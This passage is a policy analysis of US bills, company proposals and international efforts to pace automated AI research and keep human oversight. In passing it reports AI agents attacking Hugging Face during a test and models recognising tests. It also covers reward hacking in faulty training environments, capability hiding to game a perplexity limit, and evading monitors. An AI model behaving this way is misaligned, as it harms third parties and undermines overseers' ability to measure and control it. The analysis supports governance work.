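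An order would normally extend to later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs, which would stop a company from copying a dangerous model's abilities into a new one. But it might not cover a successor whose training code the suspended model wrote, because code that runs training is different from data a model learns from. This could be a significant gap for automated research.

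These orders would also be the only way for any official, including the President, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The government did not publish its June directive to Anthropic, but under the bill, officials who restricted a model because of such a risk would have to give reasons and notify Congress within three days. They might still avoid the procedure by citing something else, such as the nationality of the model's users.

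### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime that would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would evaluate the models. The laboratory in the example would not need a release licence for a model it did not release, although the bill would also let the government block dangerous models.

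The SAFE AI Act would begin earlier. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline on 19 November and have since circulated a discussion draft. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal as well as external use. They would therefore examine the January model before it started work on its successor. (Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill with the same name.)

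The draft is also the first bill to deal directly with RSI, according to Hashim and colleagues. Under it, CAISI could require companies to limit how fast their models' abilities grow and to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

These powers would change what an official has to prove. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary has to argue that research could lead to a catastrophe. If CAISI had required a laboratory to have people review every important change to training code, CAISI would only have to show that the laboratory had stopped the reviews. A limit on speed would be harder to enforce. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up had a wide margin of error, so a company accused of exceeding a speed-up limit of 2 could easily dispute the figure.

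The Commerce Secretary could also block the release of an unacceptably dangerous model. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, so a company like Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents attacked during a test, would have a clearer basis for claiming compensation.

Most of these measures would take effect 18 months after the bill became law. If the President signed it in March 2027, they would apply from September 2028. By then, a laboratory with a 26-week development cycle would have built three more generations of models, and one with a 13-week cycle six. But emergency orders would be available almost immediately.

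### Energy Department tests, kill switches and a ban

In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed S. 2938, a bill that would require federal testing of AI systems trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. A developer would have to keep such a system off the market until it met the criteria of a new Energy Department testing programme, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025) lists fines of at least $1 million a day for violations.

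The stated purpose of the programme in the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is to give Congress evidence for later regulation. The Energy Department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days, using results from tests that cover what the U.S. Senate version calls "automated AI development capabilities", among other subjects. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could end civilisation, welcomed the bill's ambition. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* notes that the department could even consider nationalisation. But the bill mainly restricts commercial use, so a laboratory could probably continue its internal research.

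The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would require companies to be able to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a serious incident. But it covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the attack on Hugging Face began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

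The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538 and S. 5493), from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Democrat, would prohibit the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency was in place to protect the public. Laboratories whose work counted as advanced development would have to stop it, even if officials had not shown that any particular model was dangerous.

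According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill's definition of superintelligence includes, among other criteria, the ability to accelerate AI research, to enter secured systems without authorisation and to keep operating when a person tries to shut it down. The first criterion alone would describe coding assistants already in use, so the definition's scope depends heavily on the others. Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat, reportedly plans a bill that would prohibit models capable of RSI until federal safeguards were in place.

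### Anthropic's proposals

Anthropic has drafted its own bill and presented it privately to lawmakers, Politico reported in October. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, independent evaluators would assess companies periodically and warn the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to halt the model. The risk would have to involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls.

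Anthropic's draft and the FRONTIER Act use similar measures of harm, but under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary acts first and the company challenges the order afterwards. Under Anthropic's draft, officials have to persuade a judge before they can stop anything. That requirement would protect companies from political interference, which Anthropic has reason to worry about after the June suspension, but it could also delay action in an emergency. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

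Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further on 30 November. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), his proposals include compulsory risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, and a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successors. Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and that Congress had to ban AI too powerful for people to control.

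The table shows how the laws and main proposals would apply to the laboratory whose progress has doubled.

| Law or proposal | Must it report the doubling? | Who could stop the research? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Not as such; it sends the state summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments | Nobody, though the attorney general can sue if it breaks its own framework |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably not, while the model stays off the EU market | Probably nobody; the Commission's powers mainly concern models on the EU market |
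| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | Only if it affects catastrophic risk, but outside assessors could report it to Commerce | Commerce Secretary, on finding an imminent catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, as revised | Probably, if the work counts as RSI | The government, if the model is dangerous |
| MONITOR Act | Not to obtain a release licence, since it releases nothing | The government, if the model is dangerous |
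| SAFE AI Act draft | Government evaluators on site would be likely to see it | CAISI, by enforcing limits on growth or rules on oversight; Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Only if the Energy Department's programme covered the model | Probably nobody, while the model stays off the market |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Reporting is secondary, because development would pause | Congress, through the pause itself |
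| Anthropic's draft | Evaluators might find it, but would have to warn Commerce only of an imminent risk | A federal judge, on evidence of an imminent risk of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage |

### Reporting the pace of research

OpenAI has called for a law requiring companies to report indicators of recursive self-improvement (RSI). This would close a gap in SB 53 and the original FRONTIER Act, under which a company mainly reports what it considers a catastrophic risk. If the law listed the pace of research as an indicator, a laboratory whose pace had doubled would have to report it even if it thought the change was harmless, and officials could draw their own conclusions.

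The Institute for Progress, a think tank that favours faster innovation, also wants Congress to require transparency about automated AI research. Its paper *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* recommends legislation on risk management, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI, which would need skilled staff to interpret the reports.

Disclosure requirements are hard to set partly because there is no agreed way to measure AI risks or progress. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) objected that OpenAI's blueprint for federal regulation relies on methods that do not yet exist for its risk evaluations, comparable reports and outside audits. Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's indexes of progress, for example, are not directly comparable. Congress could start with the simpler records that Chan and colleagues recommended, such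 as lists of AI systems' permissions.

### Burden and secrecy

Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, opposes an alliance of progressive Democrats and populist Republicans to constrain AI development. The center's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) urges Congress to focus on American leadership and faster adoption instead.

The direct cost of disclosure would be small for the largest developers. A very large developer under the FRONTIER Act has spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, so paying $20 million a year for assessments would add less than 1% to that spending. Senior researchers' time and any delay to their work could cost much more.

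Badly designed rules could also reward carelessness. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, argues that regulation should not put more cautious laboratories at a disadvantage. A company that investigates its agents thoroughly will find more incidents to report than one that hardly looks. Outside assessors would reduce this problem because they could find incidents the company missed or preferred not to look for.

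Companies also worry that reports could reveal their methods to rivals or foreign spies. The FRONTIER Act would let them redact trade secrets and security details from published versions, while officials could see the full text. This improves on METR's study of Anthropic, in which no official could check whether the redactions were fair. But any state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports, summaries of internal risks and outside assessments, so up to 50 more offices could hold information that rivals or spies might try to steal.

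### State laws

The FRONTIER Act as introduced would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the main subjects of California's and New York's laws. Companies prefer a single federal rulebook to 50 state ones, and Lieu has cited the prospect of 50 sets of rules to argue for federal legislation.

States reply that Congress could replace working laws with weak ones. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws in an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill in the title was a Utah Republican legislator's, and it failed after the White House objected to it. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the Act the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought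 its sweeping pre-emption would make it harmful on balance.

Recent proposals seem to favor letting states keep stronger laws. Trahan's revised bill, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act would all do so. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some of those laws, including California's, but InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei's November proposal would let states set stricter rules. The drawback is that companies could still face different requirements in different states.

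### Competition with China

President Trump has warned that strict rules could slow American companies and help China catch up. To address this risk, Amodei wants to slow China too by blocking shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and cutting off Chinese access to data centres abroad. With a larger lead, American companies could be more careful without falling behind.

The objection is much stronger against some proposals than others. A quarterly report would hardly slow a laboratory down, whereas the Sanders–Casar pause could stop its research for as long as it took to create a federal agency. The administration also weakened its own case in December 2025 by agreeing to let Nvidia sell H200 chips, which companies use to train and run AI, to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese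 buyers, but none had shipped, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments.

### A joint select committee

The left-leaning Center for American Progress wants Congress to form a joint select committee, with members from both chambers, to deal with automated AI research. In *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, the center argues that the potential danger is serious and urgent enough to require decisive action.

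Congress has sent AI bills to several different committees, which supports the idea of a joint committee. The AI Kill Switch Act went to the House Homeland Security Committee, the Hawley–Blumenthal bill to the Senate Commerce Committee, and a bill to protect AI whistleblowers to the House committee on education and the workforce. A joint committee could consider laboratories' internal use of AI, security and staff protections together, and build expertise that members of separate committees may lack.

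But a new committee would take time to set up, and it could not pass a law by itself. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* notes that earlier working groups and committees on AI produced little beyond basic proposals and road maps. Even strong formal powers may not be enough. In 2011 Congress created a joint committee on the federal deficit and promised a quick vote in both chambers on any plan it produced, but its members could not agree on one.

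A new AI committee could also take power from existing committee leaders. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker of the House in January, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI. Some incoming chairs have since lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to a Semafor report that Lau and colleagues cite. Senator Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee, but on 1 December he lost the race for Senate Democratic leader to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position.

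### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. But most Senate bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. To override a veto with every member voting, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

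The bills have some Republican support. Obernolte wrote the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, Maloy is backing the SAFE AI Act, and Moran co-sponsors the kill switch bill and helps lead a new bipartisan House caucus on AI safety. But Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised bill, so the changes that made it stronger on RSI and state law may have lost the bill its most important Republican supporter.

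Trump's position is harder to predict. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that he has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. But he has also spoken in favour of kill switches, and the companies that signed his September accord accepted that their commitments might become law. A narrow bill on reporting and emergency shutdowns therefore has a better chance of passing than a licensing system or a ban.

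Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu wants a vote on his kill switch bill before then. Lawmakers could attach a disclosure rule to the annual defence bill, which they used to create the Pentagon's AI futures committee and now hope to use for restrictions on chip exports. Trump would find this harder to veto than a separate bill because the defence bill also authorises military programmes and pay. He vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, but Congress overrode him.

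## Limits on the pace of development and agreement between states

An Act of Congress could slow American laboratories but not Chinese ones, and a laboratory that slows down alone may lose business to one that doesn't. Limiting the pace of AI development therefore requires a rule that several companies, and eventually several governments, will accept and can check. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported limits in autumn 2026, but they disagree about what to measure, and neither has named a level of ability at which work should stop.

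### Choosing what to limit

A workable limit needs something to measure, a threshold, someone to check compliance and a consequence for exceeding the threshold. Suppose several laboratories agree that no agent may start a large training run until two named employees have approved it. An outside inspector compares the list of runs with the list of approvals. A single unapproved run breaches the limit, and the laboratory may not start another large run for a month. The rule is easy to check because runs and approvals leave records, but it does little for oversight if the employees approve every run without reading the proposal.

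Recursive self-improvement (RSI) itself is harder to define. The computer scientist John Thickstun points out in Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. A ban on all such feedback would therefore outlaw routine work.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, has a project on separating routine AI development from recursive self-improvement. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, the institute's director for AI security research, asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. In one laboratory, a model may suggest changes to the training code and wait for an engineer, while in another the same model may make the changes, start the training run and decide how many processors to use. A line between these configurations would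 depend on what agents have permission to do. A laboratory can list those permissions, but managers could still widen them a little at a time.

RAND researchers Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* that no AI system disclosed so far sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. A ban on either would therefore not stop any publicly known work, which makes it a natural candidate for a first limit. It would also not slow the current acceleration in AI research, because people still direct that research.

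Other rules would limit the models or the speed of progress.

| What the rule limits | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Outsiders can estimate it from chips and electricity | Better algorithms produce stronger models with the same computing power |
| Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text | Developers can measure it before they know what the model can do | It leaves out what the model learns in later training |
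| Test scores of finished models | They are closest to what the model can do | The best models reach the top of the tests or recognise that they are in one |
| Speed of AI progress | It addresses acceleration directly | Estimates are uncertain and need months of data |
| What agents may do without approval | It protects human decisions directly | Approval can become a formality |

The first rule, a cap on computing power, would have allowed most of Anthropic's progress in 2026 if set at 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. California's SB 53 and several bills in Congress use that threshold to decide which models count as frontier models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed in December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to the Chinese technology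 site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

### How OpenAI's measure works

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different yardstick on 22 November in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how much probability it gave, on average, to the tokens that actually came next. For a text of N tokens, where p<sub>1</sub> is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, and so on:

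log-perplexity = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>N</sub>) ÷ N

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the log-perplexity. Suppose a model gives the four correct tokens in a short text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. The model has done as well as if it had picked at random from four equally likely tokens each time, so its perplexity is 4 and its log-perplexity is 1.39. A better model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/2 has a perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69. Developers also call log-perplexity "loss", and they measure it after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text.

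Pachocki published OpenAI's figures as log-perplexity. The last two columns convert them, assuming that he used natural logarithms, which is the usual practice.

| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began solving major open problems in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
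| Level at which Pachocki expects further "transformative" abilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | about 50% |

The differences look small, but Pachocki argues that surprising abilities appear as the number falls, and that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which values. He wants developers to agree on a limit and not to cross it until people are better at understanding and monitoring AI. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes out. He thinks AI could produce many rapid improvements in pretraining as early as 2027, and that safety work would probably not keep up.

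On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, adopted the idea of limiting how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as safeguards improved or as people became more capable. According to Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’*, the two argued that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it was far beyond human understanding. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. For the first threshold, this would mean showing that it could reliably monitor the model, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

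OpenAI has suggested what a limit could measure, but Pachocki set no initial limit or date, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. OpenAI also did not specify what governments should do or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*.

The figures are also hard to compare between companies. Pachocki measured how well each model predicts OpenAI's internal code, which the company is unlikely to share with its rivals. Companies also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the score. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, consider this problem fixable and think a third party could fairly easily build a set of texts for all companies to use.

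### Anthropic's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and agreed that the industry must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight, but he thought using loss as a limit had three drawbacks.

It leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practises tasks such as programming and is rewarded for doing them well. Kaplan compared the loss of several OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The figures appear in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, on the Chinese site IT之家.

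| OpenAI model | Loss (lower is better) | Ability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. A limit on pretraining would also have missed most of the progress over a longer period. Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all the progress in that time came from later training. Pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3, so a limit on it would matter more now than in 2024.

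Kaplan's next objection was that developers could cheat. Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example, in which a company trains a model never to use the letter Z. The model gives a probability of zero to any token containing that letter, so its perplexity on ordinary text is infinite, although it is still very capable. A less extreme version would be harder to notice. Suppose a model would normally score 0.69, but its developer trains it to give a probability of 10<sup>−100</sup> to one token in every thousand. Each of those tokens adds 230 to the total, which raises the average to 0.92. The developer could then present one of the most capable models in the world as slightly weaker than GPT-4.

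To catch a company hiding its model's abilities, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to bring those abilities out. Some cases would still be unclear. For example, training a model to predict several tokens at once might lower its scores even if the company wasn't trying to hide anything.

Kaplan also feared that a cap on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this training and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents. An agent that earns rewards by exploiting a fault in its environment may learn to look for faults elsewhere. In automated tests, Anthropic also found less misalignment in its larger models than in smaller ones,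 although Kaplan cautioned that the larger models are better at recognising tests.

Pachocki had already said that one weakness of his measure is that it leaves out later training, and OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests, so the two companies agree more than the exchange suggests. Kaplan would also measure the abilities of finished models, their skill at evading monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Of these, skill at evading monitors bears most directly on human oversight, because a company could pass a test of general ability while its monitors were failing.

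Larsen and colleagues argue that even with a better score, a cap would not stop researchers from discovering better training methods and saving them for later. If the methods became twice as efficient every six months, a laboratory that had waited a year could train four times as efficiently on the day the cap ended. Progress might then jump, and anyone who stole the methods in the meantime could use them without respecting the cap. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on perplexity if an independent body enforces it, because even a temporary delay gives people time. They would prefer to restrict research on the methods as well.

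### The calls to slow down

In late July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of the main AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Import AI 467*, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, counts about 1,337 signatories, including the chief scientists of several laboratories and the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence. The signatories wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked for the means to carry out a slowdown if it became necessary, not for an immediate one.

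The pressure grew in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". His comments drew more than 150 million views, according to The Business Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). In an essay published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." Altman agreed the same day, according to TimesLIVE's *OpenAI’s Altman calls AI extinction risk ‘unacceptable’* (2026), and so did Elon Musk.

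Altman explained two days later that by pacing he did not mean stopping. He said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the work is safe enough, before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. According to Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he thought companies could begin without new laws and would need governments most for international coordination.

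Both companies have since accepted some delay. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September for safety and security work. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic put off pretraining its next flagship model from November to January. It is also moving more than 100 staff to safety and security, in addition to dozens already moved. Amodei said that no incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if progress on safety was too slow. Smaller research projects continue, so Anthropic will recover some of the lost time.

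These pauses show that a company can stop a large project at its own expense. They reveal less about whether companies would accept an outside rule, because each company chose when to pause, for how long and what to exempt.

On 30 November, Amodei proposed a more specific rule, under which a much stronger model could not help build its successors for 60 to 90 days. A regulator could extend this wait. For the first 14 days after training any model, the company could use it only for safety, alignment and security research. Amodei compared the waits to the control rods that slow a nuclear reactor.

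How much a wait slows research depends on the length of the development cycle. A wait of 60 to 90 days takes up between a third and a half of a 26-week cycle. It takes up between two-thirds and nearly all of a 13-week cycle, so the newest model could do little to help develop its immediate successor. An inspector could check compliance with the rule from access logs, without measuring intelligence. But the company could use an older model for the work in the meantime, and somebody would have to decide which new models were "much stronger".

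Not everybody trusts the companies' motives. In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulations that would protect it from competitors. Semafor's Reed Albergotti has argued that slower progress would help the companies financially, because each new generation of models costs far more than the last. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, rejects the call to slow down, though his company also has a financial interest because it sells AI chips. A joint slowdown could also break competition law, which normally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit their output. OpenAI has asked lawmakers whether a joint slowdown would be legal. A limit set by statute would avoid that problem.

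### Britain, the United Nations and the Paris Call

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wants countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He announced this on 30 November, after a serious AI-assisted attack on Britain's welfare department. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Burnham plans to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact". ITPro lists the four guardrails he proposes:

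- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

The first guardrail is close to a definition of human oversight, and the next two would help outsiders check whether that oversight exists. Burnham has not yet proposed a measurement or a penalty. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus and its declarations are not legally binding, so either country could block the text or ignore it.

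Burnham relied on evidence from UK AISI, which had found that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, the doubling time had fallen to less than five months, and later models have improved faster still. Over two years, tasks become 8 times as long if they double every eight months and about 28 times as long if they double every five. This is good evidence that one dangerous ability is improving quickly, but weaker evidence about recursive self-improvement, because UK AISI measured hacking and not how much AI contributed to research. It also did not measure oversight.

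On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The UN does not yet have a text for this framework. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so his successor will have to pursue it and will have no power to make governments agree.

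In an earlier, smaller agreement, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States and China, the two governments that a limit on frontier research would need most, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

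### China's position

Chinese officials have begun to describe the danger in similar terms. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay published in November in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that frontier models were already showing signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The same month, China's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life cycle of AI systems.

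A standard for the whole life cycle could apply to training and internal use, which most American rules only partly cover. But China could write strict standards and still want its laboratories to catch up as fast as possible. The essay is evidence that people near the leadership take loss of control seriously, but it is far from an offer to slow down.

The United States and China had planned talks on AI for November, but the talks do not seem to have produced an agreement on the pace of development by early December. On 1 December, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was still urging the US government to try to negotiate one.

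In November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government wanted to hand that decision to AI anyway, and the agreement required no inspections. A limit on AI research would be much harder to accept, because each country would have to give up something it wants and trust the other to do the same.

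### The security case against slowing down

The main security argument against a slowdown is that a rival may not stop. Suppose American laboratories are eight months ahead of Chinese ones and pause for six. If the Chinese laboratories continue, the American lead shrinks to two months, and a pause of more than eight months would put China ahead. China might then have better hacking tools and military planning systems, and the world would still face whatever risk the pause was meant to avoid.

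Amodei accepts part of this argument. He considers a complete pause "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants to slow development only as far as the American lead allows, and to lengthen that lead by restricting China's access to chips. In Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, Ball worries that fear of recursive self-improvement leads people to ignore the harm a slowdown would do to growth and national security.

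Lifland (2026) replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that this plan would not gain enough time. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, much longer than the American lead. He would have the United States pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China was determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

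The disagreement is largely about how long safety research will take. The United States can slow down alone for a few extra months without losing its lead, but no plausible lead is long enough to cover five years of research, so a slowdown of that length would need China's agreement.

Rivals may also have a common interest in control. A government that builds an AI it cannot control does not gain the AI's power, and it endangers everyone else. The security argument therefore depends on whether the winner of the race can control what it builds, and is weakest if neither side can. The Truthdig opinion article *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026) criticises the US administration for treating technological primacy as a security imperative, which lets it portray any slowdown as dangerous. But a shared interest is not enough for an agreement. Each government might prefer a joint slowdown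 to a race and still race, because it fears being the only one to slow down. Reliable inspection would reduce that fear.

### Checking an agreement through chips

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to inspect, because large training runs need thousands of them and a great deal of electricity. If each chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, about 32,000 chips would need 90 days to complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and they would use tens of megawatts of power. Satellites can photograph a site of that size, and inspectors could count its chips.

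Counting chips does not reveal what they are doing, so *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposes that each chip occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory. The developer would keep records of every training run and later show inspectors that the records matched the snapshots. Governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly build up a large stock. Inspectors could then confirm how much computing power a run had used without necessarily taking a copy of the model.

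Baker, Kulp and colleagues looked at a wider range of methods in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025). They identified six largely independent approaches, including security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Several methods together are harder to cheat than one. But Baker and colleagues cautioned that developers had yet to build or thoroughly test many of the technologies.

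More efficient training is harder to detect because it needs fewer chips. If a frontier model needs only 10<sup>25</sup> operations, about 3,200 of the chips in the example can train it in 90 days. A large company could hide that work among the chips that serve its customers, unless inspectors could tell the two uses apart. The methods for doing so work poorly for reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its time producing answers, so the training looks more like ordinary use.

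Even perfect chip records would not show whether people were in control. They could show that a laboratory ran 500 experiments on a certain day, but not whether a person or an AI agent chose them, or whether anyone understood the results.

### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes how states could restrain each other without trust. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang now leads AI at Meta. They argue that if one state tried to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that this threat would deter any state from trying. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

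A rival would begin by spying on the project. It could then secretly damage training runs through hacking or insiders and, if that failed, move on to open cyberattacks or even missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang were particularly worried about "intelligence recursion", AI research that no longer needs people. They recommended that states make clear in advance what would provoke an attack, and build data centres far from cities so that a strike would kill fewer people. They also wanted states to keep chips out of the hands of terrorists and other dangerous groups.

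Critics doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. In *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND questioned whether threats of sabotage would produce a stable balance. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everybody can see, whereas under mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) a state has to attack first, because of something it believes its rival is about to achieve. If the target also has nuclear weapons, a strike on its data centres could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

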